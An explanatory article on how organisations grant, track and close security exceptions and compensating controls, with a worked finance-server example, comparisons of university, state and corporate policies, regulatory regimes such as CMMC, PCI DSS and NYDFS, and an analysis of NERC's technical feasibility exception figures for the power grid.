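# Security exceptions and waivers, and how temporary exemptions become permanent

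## What is a security exception?

A security exception is an approved departure from an organisation's security rules. For example, a company may require every server to receive security fixes within two weeks of their release, but let one server wait longer because the accounts department cannot spare it. Companies, universities and government agencies all grant exceptions, mostly in writing and mostly for a limited time. Some stay in force long after the reason for them has gone.

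### The basic terms

A security policy is the written statement of an organisation's security rules, usually kept on its intranet. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) describes it as covering the organisation's security objectives, employees' responsibilities, the behaviour expected of them and the sanctions for non-compliance.

A control is a measure that the policy requires, such as a password rule, a patch deadline or a limit on who may read a file. Controls can be administrative or legal as well as technical, according to the entry *security control and privacy control* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

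A security exception releases someone from a control. The Kansas Information Technology Executive Council's *Information Security Exception Policy* (2025), which applies to the state's executive agencies, defines it as a formal authorisation to deviate from a policy, standard, procedure or control for a defined period, with compensating controls in place. Only the authorisation is essential, and some organisations set no time limit.

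A compensating control is a substitute safeguard that applies while the normal control does not. Definitions differ on how much protection it must provide. Under NIST's *compensating controls* entry, it must provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Under the Kansas definition, the alternative measures only have to reduce the risk, so an agency can meet the definition and still be less safe than if it had followed the rule.

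Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named official to live with a known risk. In US federal practice this is the *authorizing official*, whom NIST describes as the person with authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Most exceptions include some risk acceptance, but either can occur without the other. A Kansas agency may receive an exception because its solution protects better than the required one, which leaves no extra risk to accept. If the state's security chief refuses an agency's request, the agency may still go ahead without an exception, provided its head approves in writing that the agency will assume the risk.

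*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a proposal for controlling what AI coding tools may release, distinguishes five decisions. One is a "dispensation", which changes when an obligation is due but not what it requires. Most organisations would also call this an exception. Koch's rule that a waived check must be recorded as "waived", never as "pass", is useful whichever terms an organisation uses.

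### The finance server, and the usual reasons

Suppose a company's policy gives administrators 14 days from release to install any security patch (a change to installed software that corrects a fault). On 10 December, a supplier releases a patch for a serious flaw in the operating system of the company's finance server, so the deadline is 24 December. Installing the patch requires restarting the server and then testing its accounting software, but the finance team is working on the year-end accounts, which it must finish by 15 January.

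The finance director asks for more time, and the head of security grants the server a 30-day exception that expires on 23 January. As a compensating control, an administrator changes the firewall so that only the finance team's computers can reach the server. The head of security signs to accept the remaining risk that an attacker who takes over one of those computers could still use the flaw.

Requests for security exceptions are ordinary. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists testing a patch and waiting for a scheduled outage among the common reasons for delaying installation, and it describes some exceptions as inevitable.

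A deadline is one common reason for an exception, and old equipment is another, since a manufacturer that has stopped supporting a product will never release a patch for it. Kansas officials may also grant an exception for a system that is about to be retired. Even when a product is still supported, its manufacturer may restrict updates. Souppaya and Scarfone mention manufacturers of safety-related equipment that make customers wait for testing and certification, and installing an update early may void the warranty. Exceptions also arise in emergencies. If a faulty patch breaks other software, for example, administrators have to leave the flaw unpatched and improvise some other protection until a better patch arrives.

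Research is a different kind of reason for an exception, because whoever wrote the rule did not foresee the work. In Washington State University's *University Policies and Procedures Manual*, one stated purpose of temporary exceptions is to keep security rules from hindering critical academic and scholarly activity. Under its *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*, the software company GitLab also considers requests based on a business or research case. Other requests are based on cost. Santa Clara University (2013) applies its process when the cost of fixing a system greatly exceeds the risk of leaving it as it is.

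These grounds end in different ways. The year-end accounts have a set date, but retiring an old machine depends on a budget, certification depends on another company, and a research project may run for as long as it yields results. A 30-day term suits the finance server because the reason for the delay should be over by then. For a machine whose supplier has gone out of business, the same term would be a guess or a formality.

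### Three things that look like an exception

An attacker who reaches the finance server on 2 January finds the same flaw whether or not anyone approved leaving it unpatched. The patch could also have been missing for three other reasons.

A missed deadline could be a violation, where the administrator knew the deadline, ignored it and asked nobody. Unlike with an exception, no one with authority has weighed the risk, added a safeguard or set a date for fixing the problem. The difference can have financial consequences. Under the University of Nebraska's *Policy Exception Standard* (2022), the university's insurance covers only systems that comply with its rules or hold an exception.

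A workaround is a method users devise themselves because the official one gets in the way of their work. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, one employee knew that policy required an encrypted memory stick but moved files on an unencrypted one and deleted the copy afterwards. Another asked outside contacts to rename files as a different type so that the company's filters would let them in. Most workarounds are also violations, but the people who use them often care about security and have their own safeguard in mind. At the imaginary company, the firewall change compensates for one weakness but could create another if an accountant whose home computer can no longer reach the server copies the ledger to a laptop.

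A misconfiguration is a mistake, such as when the program that installs patches stops working on a finance server and nobody notices. NIST's *misconfiguration* entry describes it as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. A second definition in the same entry includes any setting that violates a configuration policy, whether or not anyone intended it. Automated scanners can detect little more than this kind of violation, so someone has to look for the approval to learn whether it was a mistake or a decision.

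The same case can also move from one category to another over time. If the finance server is still unpatched on 24 January and nobody has extended the exception, the company is violating its own policy. After a few years and some staff changes, a new administrator who comes across the server would probably assume the missing patch was a mistake.

### What happens without a formal route

When an organisation grants no exceptions, people still break its security rules because of deadlines, old machines or impatience, and the security team no longer knows where this happens.

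Kirlappos and colleagues analyzed 118 interviews with employees of one large multinational company. Forty-three interviewees said they had worked outside the rules when a security mechanism blocked their work. Thirteen described colleagues using each other's accounts because getting their own access took so long. One new team member waited about four months, by which time he was about to leave. The researchers called such practices "shadow security" because security staff and senior management usually could not see them. Employees were willing to report problems but had no effective way to do so, and line managers, who also had work to deliver, tended to go along with the workarounds.

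The study's interviewees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so the counts do not show how common the behaviour is elsewhere. The study also did not compare companies that have an exception process with companies that lack one, so it is only an inference, though a natural one, that a formal route would have brought these departures into the open. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reasons similarly in *Shadow IT*, its guidance on equipment and services that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. It attributes most of the problem to people trying to get their job done, and recommends a simple and effective process for handling their requests. The same pattern has since appeared with AI tools. Employees often turn to unapproved ones because the approved ones do not meet their needs or because the policy is unclear, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of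 growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*.

A formal process also has to be quick enough to use. The multinational had a procedure for granting access, but employees borrowed logins because it was slow. At Weber State University, the information security office reviews exception requests at a monthly meeting. That may suit a university, but an administrator could miss a 14-day patch deadline while waiting for the next meeting.

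### The document and the setting

An exception usually exists both as a document and as a software setting that makes the departure from policy possible. The document is a signed form or an entry in the exception register, which lists the exceptions in force with their owners, reasons and expiry dates.

The finance server's exception is recorded on one form with one end date, but it involves three changes to settings. An administrator has put the server on a hold list in the patching tool, which would otherwise have restarted it on Christmas Eve. Someone has also set the vulnerability scanner to stop reporting the missing patch. The firewall change is the third. Under the policy, the exception ends on 23 January, but unless the company has linked the exception register to its tools, the server stays on the hold list until someone removes it. That person may work in a different team from whoever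 closes the form, and may never hear that it has closed.

The setting can also exempt more than the document allows. The head of security approved a delay for one patch, but if the tool can only hold back all patches for a server, the server will also miss the January and February patches without anyone having approved it.

Souppaya and Scarfone anticipate part of this problem. When an organisation puts a temporary safeguard in place, they advise it to set and enforce one schedule for installing the patch and another for removing the safeguard.

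An exception written into software, such as a clause telling a detection rule not to raise an alert, is called an exclusion, and some exceptions exist only in this form. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of a public collection of intrusion detection rules, describes a rule that raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus removed and re-created such tasks, which caused false alarms. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for actions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people, and explained the reason in a comment. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider the fix sound and proportionate, but call it "permanent by default" because neither the rule nor the collection records any condition for reconsidering it.

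### Three routes to permanence

An exception has become permanent in practice when its original reason no longer applies or its original term has expired, but the departure continues and nothing under way will end it. The finance server's exception could become permanent in three ways.

The first is repeated renewal. The accounts run late, so the finance director asks for another 30 days. The exception is extended again in February because the auditors want nothing on the server to change, and again for the end of the first quarter. Every extension has a reason and a signature. Some organisations try to make renewal a real decision. Kansas limits an exception to one year and requires a new risk assessment and a justification for any extension, and GitLab requires a new, approved request each time, but neither limits the number of extensions.

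The second way an exception becomes permanent is by expiring only on paper. The exception lapses on 23 January and somebody marks it closed in the register, but the server stays on the hold list. This leaves the company worse informed than repeated renewal does, because its managers now believe the server has been patched. If the administrator also believed this and removed the firewall change, the server has neither the patch nor the protection that was meant to replace it.

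On the third route, the exception never had an end date. The form might read "until we replace the accounting software", with no replacement planned. Weber State University describes its exceptions as temporary and reviews each one at least once a year, but its published process sets no maximum term. The department that asked for the exception must tell the security office when it no longer needs it. Exclusions like the one for Defender have no form or review at all. An open-ended exception continues until somebody ends it, without the decision that a renewal would require.

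Each route leaves different evidence. An auditor can use the exception register to count renewals and find entries without an expiry date. Exceptions that have expired on paper but are still in effect look closed in the register, and exclusions that never had a form do not appear there, so the auditor has to inspect the software to find either. One exception can also take more than one route, for instance if it is renewed twice and then expires while the hold stays in place.

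A lasting departure from a rule is not always a failure. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest moving machines with similar long-term exceptions into their own maintenance group, with a plan written for equipment that cannot follow the normal schedule. The organisation has then openly changed its rule for those machines, so they no longer need an exception.

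## How is an exception granted, reviewed and closed?

An exception normally begins with a written request, followed by a risk assessment, a compensating control, an approval, an entry in the exception register and an expiry date. It should end with somebody checking that the system follows the rule again. At the imaginary company, the finance director, a security analyst, the head of security and an administrator handle these steps for the finance server. Each knows only part of the situation, and approval burdens some of them more than others.

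### Request and risk assessment

The finance director fills in a request form in mid-December. She knows how much a restart would disrupt the year-end accounts, but probably knows little about the flaw. The form takes her an hour and approval would protect her deadline, so she has no reason to ask for less time than she might need.

A well-designed form collects the information the approver needs. The Indiana Office of Technology's *Exceptions Management Policy*, which applies to the state bodies that the office supports, requires requesters to identify the exact provision they cannot meet and give the business justification, the risks, the compensating controls and a plan for fixing the problem. The plan must include a date and state whether existing resources are enough to meet it and, if not, what else is needed. The finance director could easily answer that an administrator will install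 the patch on 16 January, the day after the accounts are due, and test the accounting software over the following week. A department whose machine no longer has a supplier would have to request the money for a replacement.

Some rules also exclude certain reasons. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card data, allows a compensating control only where a technical or business constraint prevents compliance. *All About INFI*, a slide presentation by O'Connor and Bloomfield from the council that publishes the standard, rules out poor planning and business convenience to please customers as reasons. The finance director might struggle to meet that test. She could not have predicted the patch, but the company prepares its year-end accounts every winter and could have reserved a few hours for urgent restarts.

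The analyst then estimates how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Analysts can find out how the flaw works and whether attackers already use it, but they depend on the finance department to tell them what the server holds. A low rating lets everybody continue working, while the analyst may have to defend a high one to a director. Under Kean University's *Exception Management Policy*, the requester supplies the risk analysis and the information security office validates it. This saves the office time, but the first estimate comes from the person who wants the exception.

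### Choosing the compensating control

The administrator proposes the firewall change because it takes a few minutes and disturbs nobody in finance. Whether it offers enough protection is a matter of judgement, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) gives unusually detailed criteria for deciding. A compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence and address the extra risk of not following the rule. It must also go beyond what the standard already requires for the same item. For example, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot compensate by locking out intruders, because the standard already requires lockouts and they don't stop someone from reading a password in transit.

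One of the standard's examples resembles the finance server, except that the supplier in the example has not yet released a patch. It combines three measures: dividing up the internal network, letting only the necessary devices connect to the vulnerable system, and monitoring all traffic to that system for intrusions. The imaginary company has restricted connections but added no monitoring, so an assessor who followed the example would probably ask for more. That would add work for the administrator, who gains nothing from the exception.

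The company must also record how it tested the compensating control and how it will maintain it. Maintenance matters even within 30 days, because another administrator tidying up the firewall could delete a rule that looks unnecessary.

### Approval and the register

The head of security now has the finance director's form, the analyst's rating and the administrator's proposal, but little time to check them. If he refuses and the accounts are late, everyone will know why. If he approves, there will probably be no break-in, but one would cost far more than late accounts, and his signature would be on the form. His decision may depend on whether the company is quicker to blame people for delays or for breaches.

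After approval, somebody enters the exception in the register. The entry should list the three changed settings as well as the terms on the form. This takes a few minutes and mainly helps whoever has to close the exception, who may not be the person who made the entry.

Managers can also use a central register to see how much risk they have accepted in total. For instance, ten reasonable exceptions may all depend on the same firewall, which is easy to miss when reading the forms one at a time. Indiana's technology office may use information from exception requests in its register of risks to the whole state government.

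### Expiry, renewal and closure

As 23 January approaches, the company has to renew the exception or close it. It now knows things it didn't know in December, such as whether the accounts are finished and whether attackers have started to use the flaw elsewhere. The finance director would again benefit from more time. The head of security faces much the same choice as before, except that he has already approved the exception once.

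Kean University asks for renewal requests at least 30 days before expiry, which leaves time to examine a year-long exception properly. But under that rule, the last day to request a renewal for the finance server would be 24 December, the day its exception took effect.

If the company does not renew the exception, the administrator takes the server off the hold list, installs the patch and turns the scanner's report back on. The scanner should then detect the patch, which is better evidence than the administrator's word. The administrator should undo the firewall change only after the scanner detects the patch. The Indiana Office of Technology similarly requires an exception to stay in place until someone has reviewed the fix and it is fully implemented.

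Hardly anyone at the company has a reason to insist on this check. The finance department has finished its accounts, the administrator has other work, and the register looks the same without it. Someone not involved in the exception therefore has to do it. At Kean University, the information security office reviews the exception register every quarter, and internal auditors check compliance during audits. The quarterly review would catch an entry that had passed its expiry date, but not a server that was still on hold.

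### Three written policies compared

Indiana limits each exception request to six months and forbids automatic renewal. If the problem persists, the state body must submit a new request with an update on its plan. Kean University allows up to 12 months and also requires a new submission, with an updated risk analysis. GitLab's general process has no maximum term, but GitLab reviews an exception as its expiry date approaches. Each GitLab policy is also supposed to define its own exception process.

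Because automatic renewal is banned, an exception cannot continue just because nobody looked at it. But as in Kansas, there is no limit on the number of requests, so an agency could keep an obsolete machine for five years with ten successful requests. It would then have ten dated versions of its plan, which a reviewer could compare to see whether the agency had made progress toward replacing the machine.

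The three also differ on who may approve an exception. In Indiana, the chief information security officer or a designee decides, and the chief information officer has the final say. Kean sends only high-risk exceptions to its chief information officer, but data owners must approve any exception that involves their data or systems, and legal and compliance staff must approve any that involve regulatory requirements.

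At GitLab, the requester's department head or the people who maintain the rule approve first, and the policy owner makes the final decision. A policy owner has a reason to protect the rule but may underestimate how much it burdens other departments. An appeal goes to the legal department, which writes an opinion on the risks of granting the exception, and then to the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who are responsible for the whole business. The opinion's focus on the risks of granting suggests that appeals are meant for requests the policy owner has refused.

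### Four binding regimes

An organisation can rewrite its own exception policy, but it has less freedom when the rules come from a law or a contract. The four regimes below cover US federal agencies, defence contractors, businesses that take card payments, and financial companies in New York. The North American power grid and federal agencies' AI systems also have their own exception rules.

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the authorising official at a US federal agency receives a system's security and privacy plan, assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The plan of action and milestones lists the remaining tasks, the resources they need and their scheduled completion dates. The official can approve the system with conditions, which is often called a conditional authorisation to operate.

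Under the *Self Attestation* template from the IRS, the US tax agency, authorisation for the whole system lasts three years on terms that the official sets. The signatory agrees to report on the plans of action at least quarterly, and the official can change the termination date if concerns about the system's security grow. Each weakness has its own completion date in the plan, but that date may slip while the authorisation still has a long time to run.

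An agency can also omit the termination date. *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide by the software company Rise8, quotes NIST guidance under which the official instead reviews the risk at a set frequency and acknowledges each time that it is still acceptable.

**US defence contractors.** The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check how contractors protect its information. Level 2 has 110 requirements and applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. A contractor that doesn't meet them all can still win a contract with a "conditional" status, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. It must score at least 88 points (80 per cent) to qualify. It can postpone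 only one-point requirements, with one exception for encryption, and it cannot postpone six specific requirements, including the rule on escorting visitors.

The contractor must close these open items within 180 days, and a closeout assessment of only those items must confirm that it has. If the contractor misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, and it cannot win further contracts that require Level 2 or above for that system until it obtains a new status. This is a stronger check than marking an entry closed, because the contractor must show that it now meets the requirement.

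The eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* section describes two categories of departure that the limit does not cover. A "temporary deficiency" is a problem that normally arises after the contractor has implemented a requirement, and for which a fix is available or in progress. It has "no standard duration". An "enduring exception" is a circumstance or system for which full compliance is not feasible, as with some medical devices and test equipment. The contractor must describe it in the system's security plan but needs no plan to fix it. Assessors score both as met if the contractor has documented the enduring exception and is reviewing the temporary deficiency and making progress on it.

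If the imaginary company were a defence contractor, the finance server would probably count as a temporary deficiency, because the company already had a working patching process and a fix exists. The 180-day limit would then not apply, since it mainly covers requirements a contractor has not yet implemented. The two categories closest to an ordinary security exception have no fixed end date.

At Level 2, the contractor does the closeout assessment itself for some contracts, and an accredited outside company does it for others. The outside assessments are now on hold. In July 2026 the department, by then rebranded the Department of War, suspended the phase that would have made them a condition of many awards from 10 November, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that contracting officers were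 told in a memo of 3 September to remove third-party assessments from current solicitations and contracts. The department objected to the cost, citing an estimate of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessor. It had planned a 60-day review, but according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the pause was still in place when small contractors testified in Congress on 18 November.

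Contractors must still assess themselves, and those that report inaccurately can lose a lot of money. In November 2026, the defence companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled with the Justice Department for $13 million, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The department alleged, among other things, that the companies had failed to carry out corrective action plans and submit accurate assessments, but it did not allege any specific cyberattack.

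For businesses that take card payments, PCI DSS sets no end date for a compensating control. Companies often use one for an old system they cannot update, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, so the need may last for years. An assessor must evaluate the control thoroughly at each annual assessment. The results go to the organisation that asked for the assessment, such as the merchant's bank or a card brand.

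A company cannot use a compensating control to excuse a task it has already missed. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from assessing a control they helped to design or implement.

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500, requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, for anyone who uses a covered company's information systems. Section 500.12, as reproduced in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, lets the company's chief information security officer (CISO) approve compensating controls in writing if they are reasonably equivalent or more secure. The company must review these controls at least once a year. The section doesn't specify who does the review, though people sometimes describe it as the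 CISO's responsibility.

A company without a CISO cannot use this option. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), the regulator reasoned that companies with relatively common systems should be able to turn on multi-factor authentication everywhere. Companies that use the option must be able to defend their choice, because the regulator often checks whether the controls are reasonable during examinations, according to Data Protection Report's *NY DFS New MFA Guidance* (2026). JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that companies must also keep the documents that support each certification of compliance or acknowledgement of non-compliance.

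| Regime | End date | Renewal | Approver | Outside visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal authorisation | Three years in the IRS template; none under ongoing authorisation | Reauthorisation, or a periodic review of the risk | Authorising official | Limited: the approver belongs to the agency |
| CMMC open items | 180 days | No extension; the contractor needs a new status | No individual: the regulation sets the conditions | Contractor or assessor reports the result to the Defense Department |
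| CMMC temporary deficiencies | None, but the contractor must show progress | Reviews at no fixed interval | Contractor documents them; assessor scores them | Low: they count as met in the reported score |
| CMMC enduring exceptions | None | None required | Contractor documents them; assessor scores them | Low: they count as met in the reported score |
| PCI DSS compensating controls | None | Evaluation at each annual assessment | Company proposes; assessor validates | Results go to the bank, card brand or other organisation that requested them |
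| New York multi-factor authentication | None | Review at least once a year | CISO, in writing | Regulator can examine the controls |

Only the CMMC open items have a fixed limit for each gap. The other rules mostly rely on recurring reviews, which work only if the reviewer is willing to refuse.

### When somebody else bears the harm

The head of security accepts a risk that falls largely on other people, such as employees and suppliers whose bank details are on the finance server, even though "accepting" a risk usually means agreeing to bear it oneself.

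To take an invented example, suppose late accounts would cost the company $20,000, and the chance of a theft through the flaw during the 30 days is 1 per cent. A theft would cost the company $1 million and its employees and suppliers another $3 million, so the expected losses are $10,000 and $30,000. Even an honest and careful approver who counts only the company's money will grant the exception, because it avoids a $20,000 cost for an expected loss of $10,000. But the total expected loss is $40,000, twice the cost of late accounts, so the right decision is to refuse. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

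The same problem can occur inside the company. The finance director gets her accounts on time, but if an attacker breaks in, the security team has to deal with it. If she also had to sign the risk acceptance, she would have a reason to ask for a shorter exception, though this would not help the suppliers.

US federal rules give the decision to accept a system's risk to someone who needs the system to run. Under the federal control reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, the authorising official either oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. That official must explicitly accept the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. People outside the agency have no part in the decision, so a taxpayer whose records are on the system cannot refuse the risk and may never hear of it.

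Other arrangements involve someone closer to the harm. Kean's data owners must agree to any exception that affects their data, although a data owner is usually an official, not the student whose records might leak. Banks and card brands, which have their own interest in preventing card fraud, can see a merchant's compensating controls in its report. A penalty like the ILC settlement makes a company pay for risks it imposed on others, but only if the government finds out.

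The person who accepts a risk may also have left before it causes harm. If the finance server's exception lasted three years, the head of security might be working elsewhere by the time an attacker found the flaw. Under a six-month limit like Indiana's, his successor would have to approve a new request soon after taking over, and would have a reason to ask why the server still lacked the patch.

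## Do formally approved waivers end on time?

Few organisations publish how long their exceptions last. In the best-documented case, the North American power grid, almost none of the exceptions had an end date to meet. Grid operators need approval to depart from certain cybersecurity rules, and the body that writes those rules must count the approvals every year. Auditors have also examined the US State Department's exceptions for embassies several times since 2013, mainly to check whether the department kept track of them.

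### How an exception works on the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves reliability standards for the US power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), certified by FERC, writes the standards and enforces them with six regional organisations. In January 2008, FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in Order No. 706.

Grid equipment stays in service for many years, and some equipment running in 2008 could not meet the new rules. For example, a device might have no way to block repeated password guesses. FERC did not want operators to scrap working equipment early, so an operator could ask for a technical feasibility exception (TFE) from certain requirements.

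FERC meant these exceptions to be temporary. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) lists the conditions FERC set. The operator needed interim safeguards, a plan for a permanent fix and a timeline for eliminating the exception. Its senior managers and the regional organisation both had to approve, and there had to be regular reviews of whether the operator still needed the exception. But an operator could avoid the timeline requirement by giving "appropriate justification".

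FERC also told NERC to report each year on how often operators used exceptions, why they needed them, and what they were doing to rely on them less. In 2013 FERC required the reports to cover expiry dates as well, including the percentage of exceptions that had none.

### The day most of them lapsed

In the year to June 2015, the regional organisations approved 342 new requests and refused two, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. They also approved 911 changes to existing exceptions and refused three. By September 2015, more than 4,300 exceptions were active in the United States.

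NERC expected over 82 per cent of the exceptions, or more than 3,500, to lapse on 1 April 2016, when a new version of the standards became mandatory. The new version had no comparable requirements that allowed exceptions. Operators did not have to replace or repair anything for them to end.

The effect of such a mass lapse on security depends on what the new version did to each requirement. If it dropped the requirement, or reworded it so that old equipment could meet it, the equipment stayed as it was. An operator would have had to change something only where the requirement survived without the option of an exception. The 82 per cent figure does not distinguish between these outcomes, so it is poor evidence that the grid became safer that April, and no evidence that operators had kept to their timelines.

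### What was left

The remaining 18 per cent would have been roughly 770 exceptions. NERC's *2022 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2022) lists 335 as of June 2022, and its *2023 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2023) lists 329 a year later. There were again 329 in June 2024. The table gives NERC's figures for the three years, with "assets" meaning the devices and systems that the exceptions cover.

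| Year to 30 June | Exceptions in force | Ended during the year | Scheduled to end, in NERC's text | Scheduled to end, in NERC's chart | Assets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 335 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 10,859 |
| 2023 | 329 | 28 | 4 | 2 | 10,500 |
| 2024 | 329 | 44 | 4 | 2 | 11,051 |

About 1 per cent of the exceptions in 2024 had a planned end, whether the right number is four or two. Even those dates may not have been firm. In 2023 NERC's chart showed two exceptions due to expire by June 2024, one in the north-eastern region and one in the south-eastern. The 2024 chart showed two due to expire by June 2025, again one in each region. These could be the same two exceptions extended by a year, or NERC may have carried the chart over from the year before. NERC also noted that operators could still amend the exceptions.

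The stated reasons help explain why there are so few dates. Of the 329 exceptions in 2024, operators justified 294 by saying that compliance was "not technically possible" and 29 by saying it was "operationally infeasible". They cited excessive cost for only three. Nearly two thirds of the exceptions concerned just two requirements, one on changing passwords periodically and one on limiting or reporting failed login attempts. An old device that cannot count failed logins will not comply until it is replaced, so its operator can name a date only if it has already decided when to buy a new one.

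Most of the 44 exceptions that ended in 2024 did so because operators replaced equipment at the end of its life with equipment that could meet the requirement. These exceptions therefore lasted as long as the old equipment did, and deadlines had little effect on when they ended.

Over a longer period the programme did shrink, from 19,801 covered assets in 2019 to 10,859 in 2022, a fall of 45 per cent. Most of the drop came between 2020 and 2021, and the number has barely moved since 2022. The number of assets matters because one exception can cover hundreds of devices, and an operator can add more by amending it, without changing the number of exceptions. In the Texas region, five exceptions held by three operators accounted for 84 per cent of the assets covered.

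A rising count can also reflect better records. When one operator in the south-east moved its records into NERC's new tracking software, it found it needed exceptions for devices it was already running. The western region received 21 of the 31 new exceptions approved in 2024, and several of those went to a single operator already facing enforcement action, as part of correcting its violations. Before these exceptions were approved, the same equipment could have been out of compliance without appearing in any of these totals.

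### Estimating how long an exception lasts

NERC publishes totals, not the start and end date of each exception, so its reports give no average lifetime. A rough estimate is still possible. If a library always has 300 books on loan and 30 come back each month, the average loan lasts about ten months. In the same way, if the number of exceptions stays steady, their average lifetime is roughly the number in force divided by the number that end each year:

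- 2022: 335 ÷ 30 ≈ 11 years
- 2023: 329 ÷ 28 ≈ 12 years
- 2024: 329 ÷ 44 ≈ 7½ years

NERC's figures for 2024 do not add up. It started the year with 329 exceptions, approved 31 new ones and ended 44, which should leave 316. NERC reported 329 and described this as no change.

The figures for individual requirements don't add up either. Exceptions from the rule on failed logins rose from 132 to 140 during the year, although 27 ended. That increase would have required 35 new exceptions, but NERC recorded only 31 new approvals across all requirements.

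The tracking software may have caused the discrepancy. In June 2023, 40 requests were awaiting a decision, and the software left the assets under those requests out of its totals, an omission NERC later corrected. If the software also left out 13 exceptions, the true starting number was 342 and the figures add up. NERC did not give this explanation, and there may be another.

NERC also counts an amended exception as approved in the year of the amendment. By that measure, 78 of the 329 exceptions, or 24 per cent, dated from 2024. But 47 of these were older exceptions that operators had changed, often only to correct the number of devices. No more than 31, or about 9 per cent, were new. The latest approval dates therefore make the exceptions look much newer than they are.

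So the estimate of seven to twelve years shows only that exceptions last many years, and the difference between 2023 and 2024 is not evidence of progress. The estimate is also an average. Exceptions for equipment that operators replace often will be much shorter, and some others may be as old as the programme.

### Did the substitutes work?

A long exception does less harm if the compensating controls are good. NERC reported in all three years that security under the exceptions was "comparable to strict compliance" with the standards, and that the exceptions had not harmed the grid's reliability. If NERC is right, the lack of end dates matters much less.

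When a regional organisation inspects an operator that is excused from a requirement, it interviews the operator's experts and samples evidence to check the compensating controls. These are typically extra physical security, network isolation, stricter firewall rules and closer monitoring of access logs. Such controls can limit the risk from the unmet requirement. For example, a satellite clock that accepts unlimited password guesses is a small risk if hardly anyone can reach it.

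But the task force that made the assessment consists of experts from NERC and the regional organisations, which run the programme and had approved the exceptions. The rules quoted in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) require substitute measures to achieve "at least a comparable level of security", so "comparable" is also the condition for granting an exception. To find that the approved exceptions had failed this test, the task force would have had to conclude that its colleagues should not have approved them. It gave its conclusion in the same words each year, qualified by "in general", and gave no figures on how many controls inspectors had tested or how many had failed.

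Operators also implement most of their compensating controls by complying with other requirements in NERC's cybersecurity standards. Those measures may well reduce the risk, but operators may have had to take many of them anyway. An independent test of NERC's claim would compare what an intruder could do to devices under exceptions with what an intruder could do to similar devices that comply.

Regional organisations turned down seven requests for exceptions in 2024. According to NERC, three listed the wrong number of assets, two covered assets that turned out not to need an exception, one had gone to the wrong region, and one was refused by accident. The reasons in 2023 were similar, and one operator had asked for its own request to be refused. None of the stated reasons was that the risk was too great or the compensating controls too weak. Regional staff may have persuaded operators to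 improve weak requests before deciding on them, in which case the approval process did more than the refusals show. Otherwise it was mostly a check on paperwork, which is close to what NERC itself came to argue.

### Order No. 919

NERC had wanted to drop prior approval for some time. In 2022 it suggested letting operators keep an exception without asking first, provided they could later show inspectors that the exception was reasonable and that they had suitable safeguards in place. It argued that the programme was becoming less useful as operators retired their old equipment, while the administrative work remained.

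The industry agreed. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for power companies, gave the example of an operator that installs a door controller in a newly secured area. The operator already has an exception for that kind of controller, and the risk and safeguards are the same, but it must seek approval again for the new one. The institute warned that delays in approval could hold up security improvements. MISO, which runs part of the grid in the central United States, described getting an exception as a long process with many steps.

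In July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve 11 cybersecurity standards, revised mainly to accommodate virtualisation, which lets one physical computer do the work of several. The revision also replaced "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements, and added the new phrase to six that had not allowed exceptions before. If an operator could demonstrate that a system was incapable of a required action, it would instead choose an equally effective alternative itself, keep a record, and show the record to inspectors.

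FERC's commissioners worried that operators would be approving their own exceptions, and that neither FERC nor NERC would know how many there were or what they were for unless an audit happened to find them. FERC also noticed that NERC had described the duty to provide an alternative safeguard only in its petition and comments, not in the standards, its glossary or its rules of procedure. An operator who read only the standards could reasonably have concluded that an incapable device needed no safeguard at all.

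NERC replied that the number of exceptions had been stable for years and that it did not expect the new phrase to change that. MISO thought that virtualisation might reduce the need for them. The Edison Electric Institute supported the new wording but argued that as the standards demand more advanced security functions, operators will need exceptions for more equipment, such as the protective relays that guard power lines against faults. This forecast conflicts with NERC's case for a lighter process, which rested on the programme being in decline.

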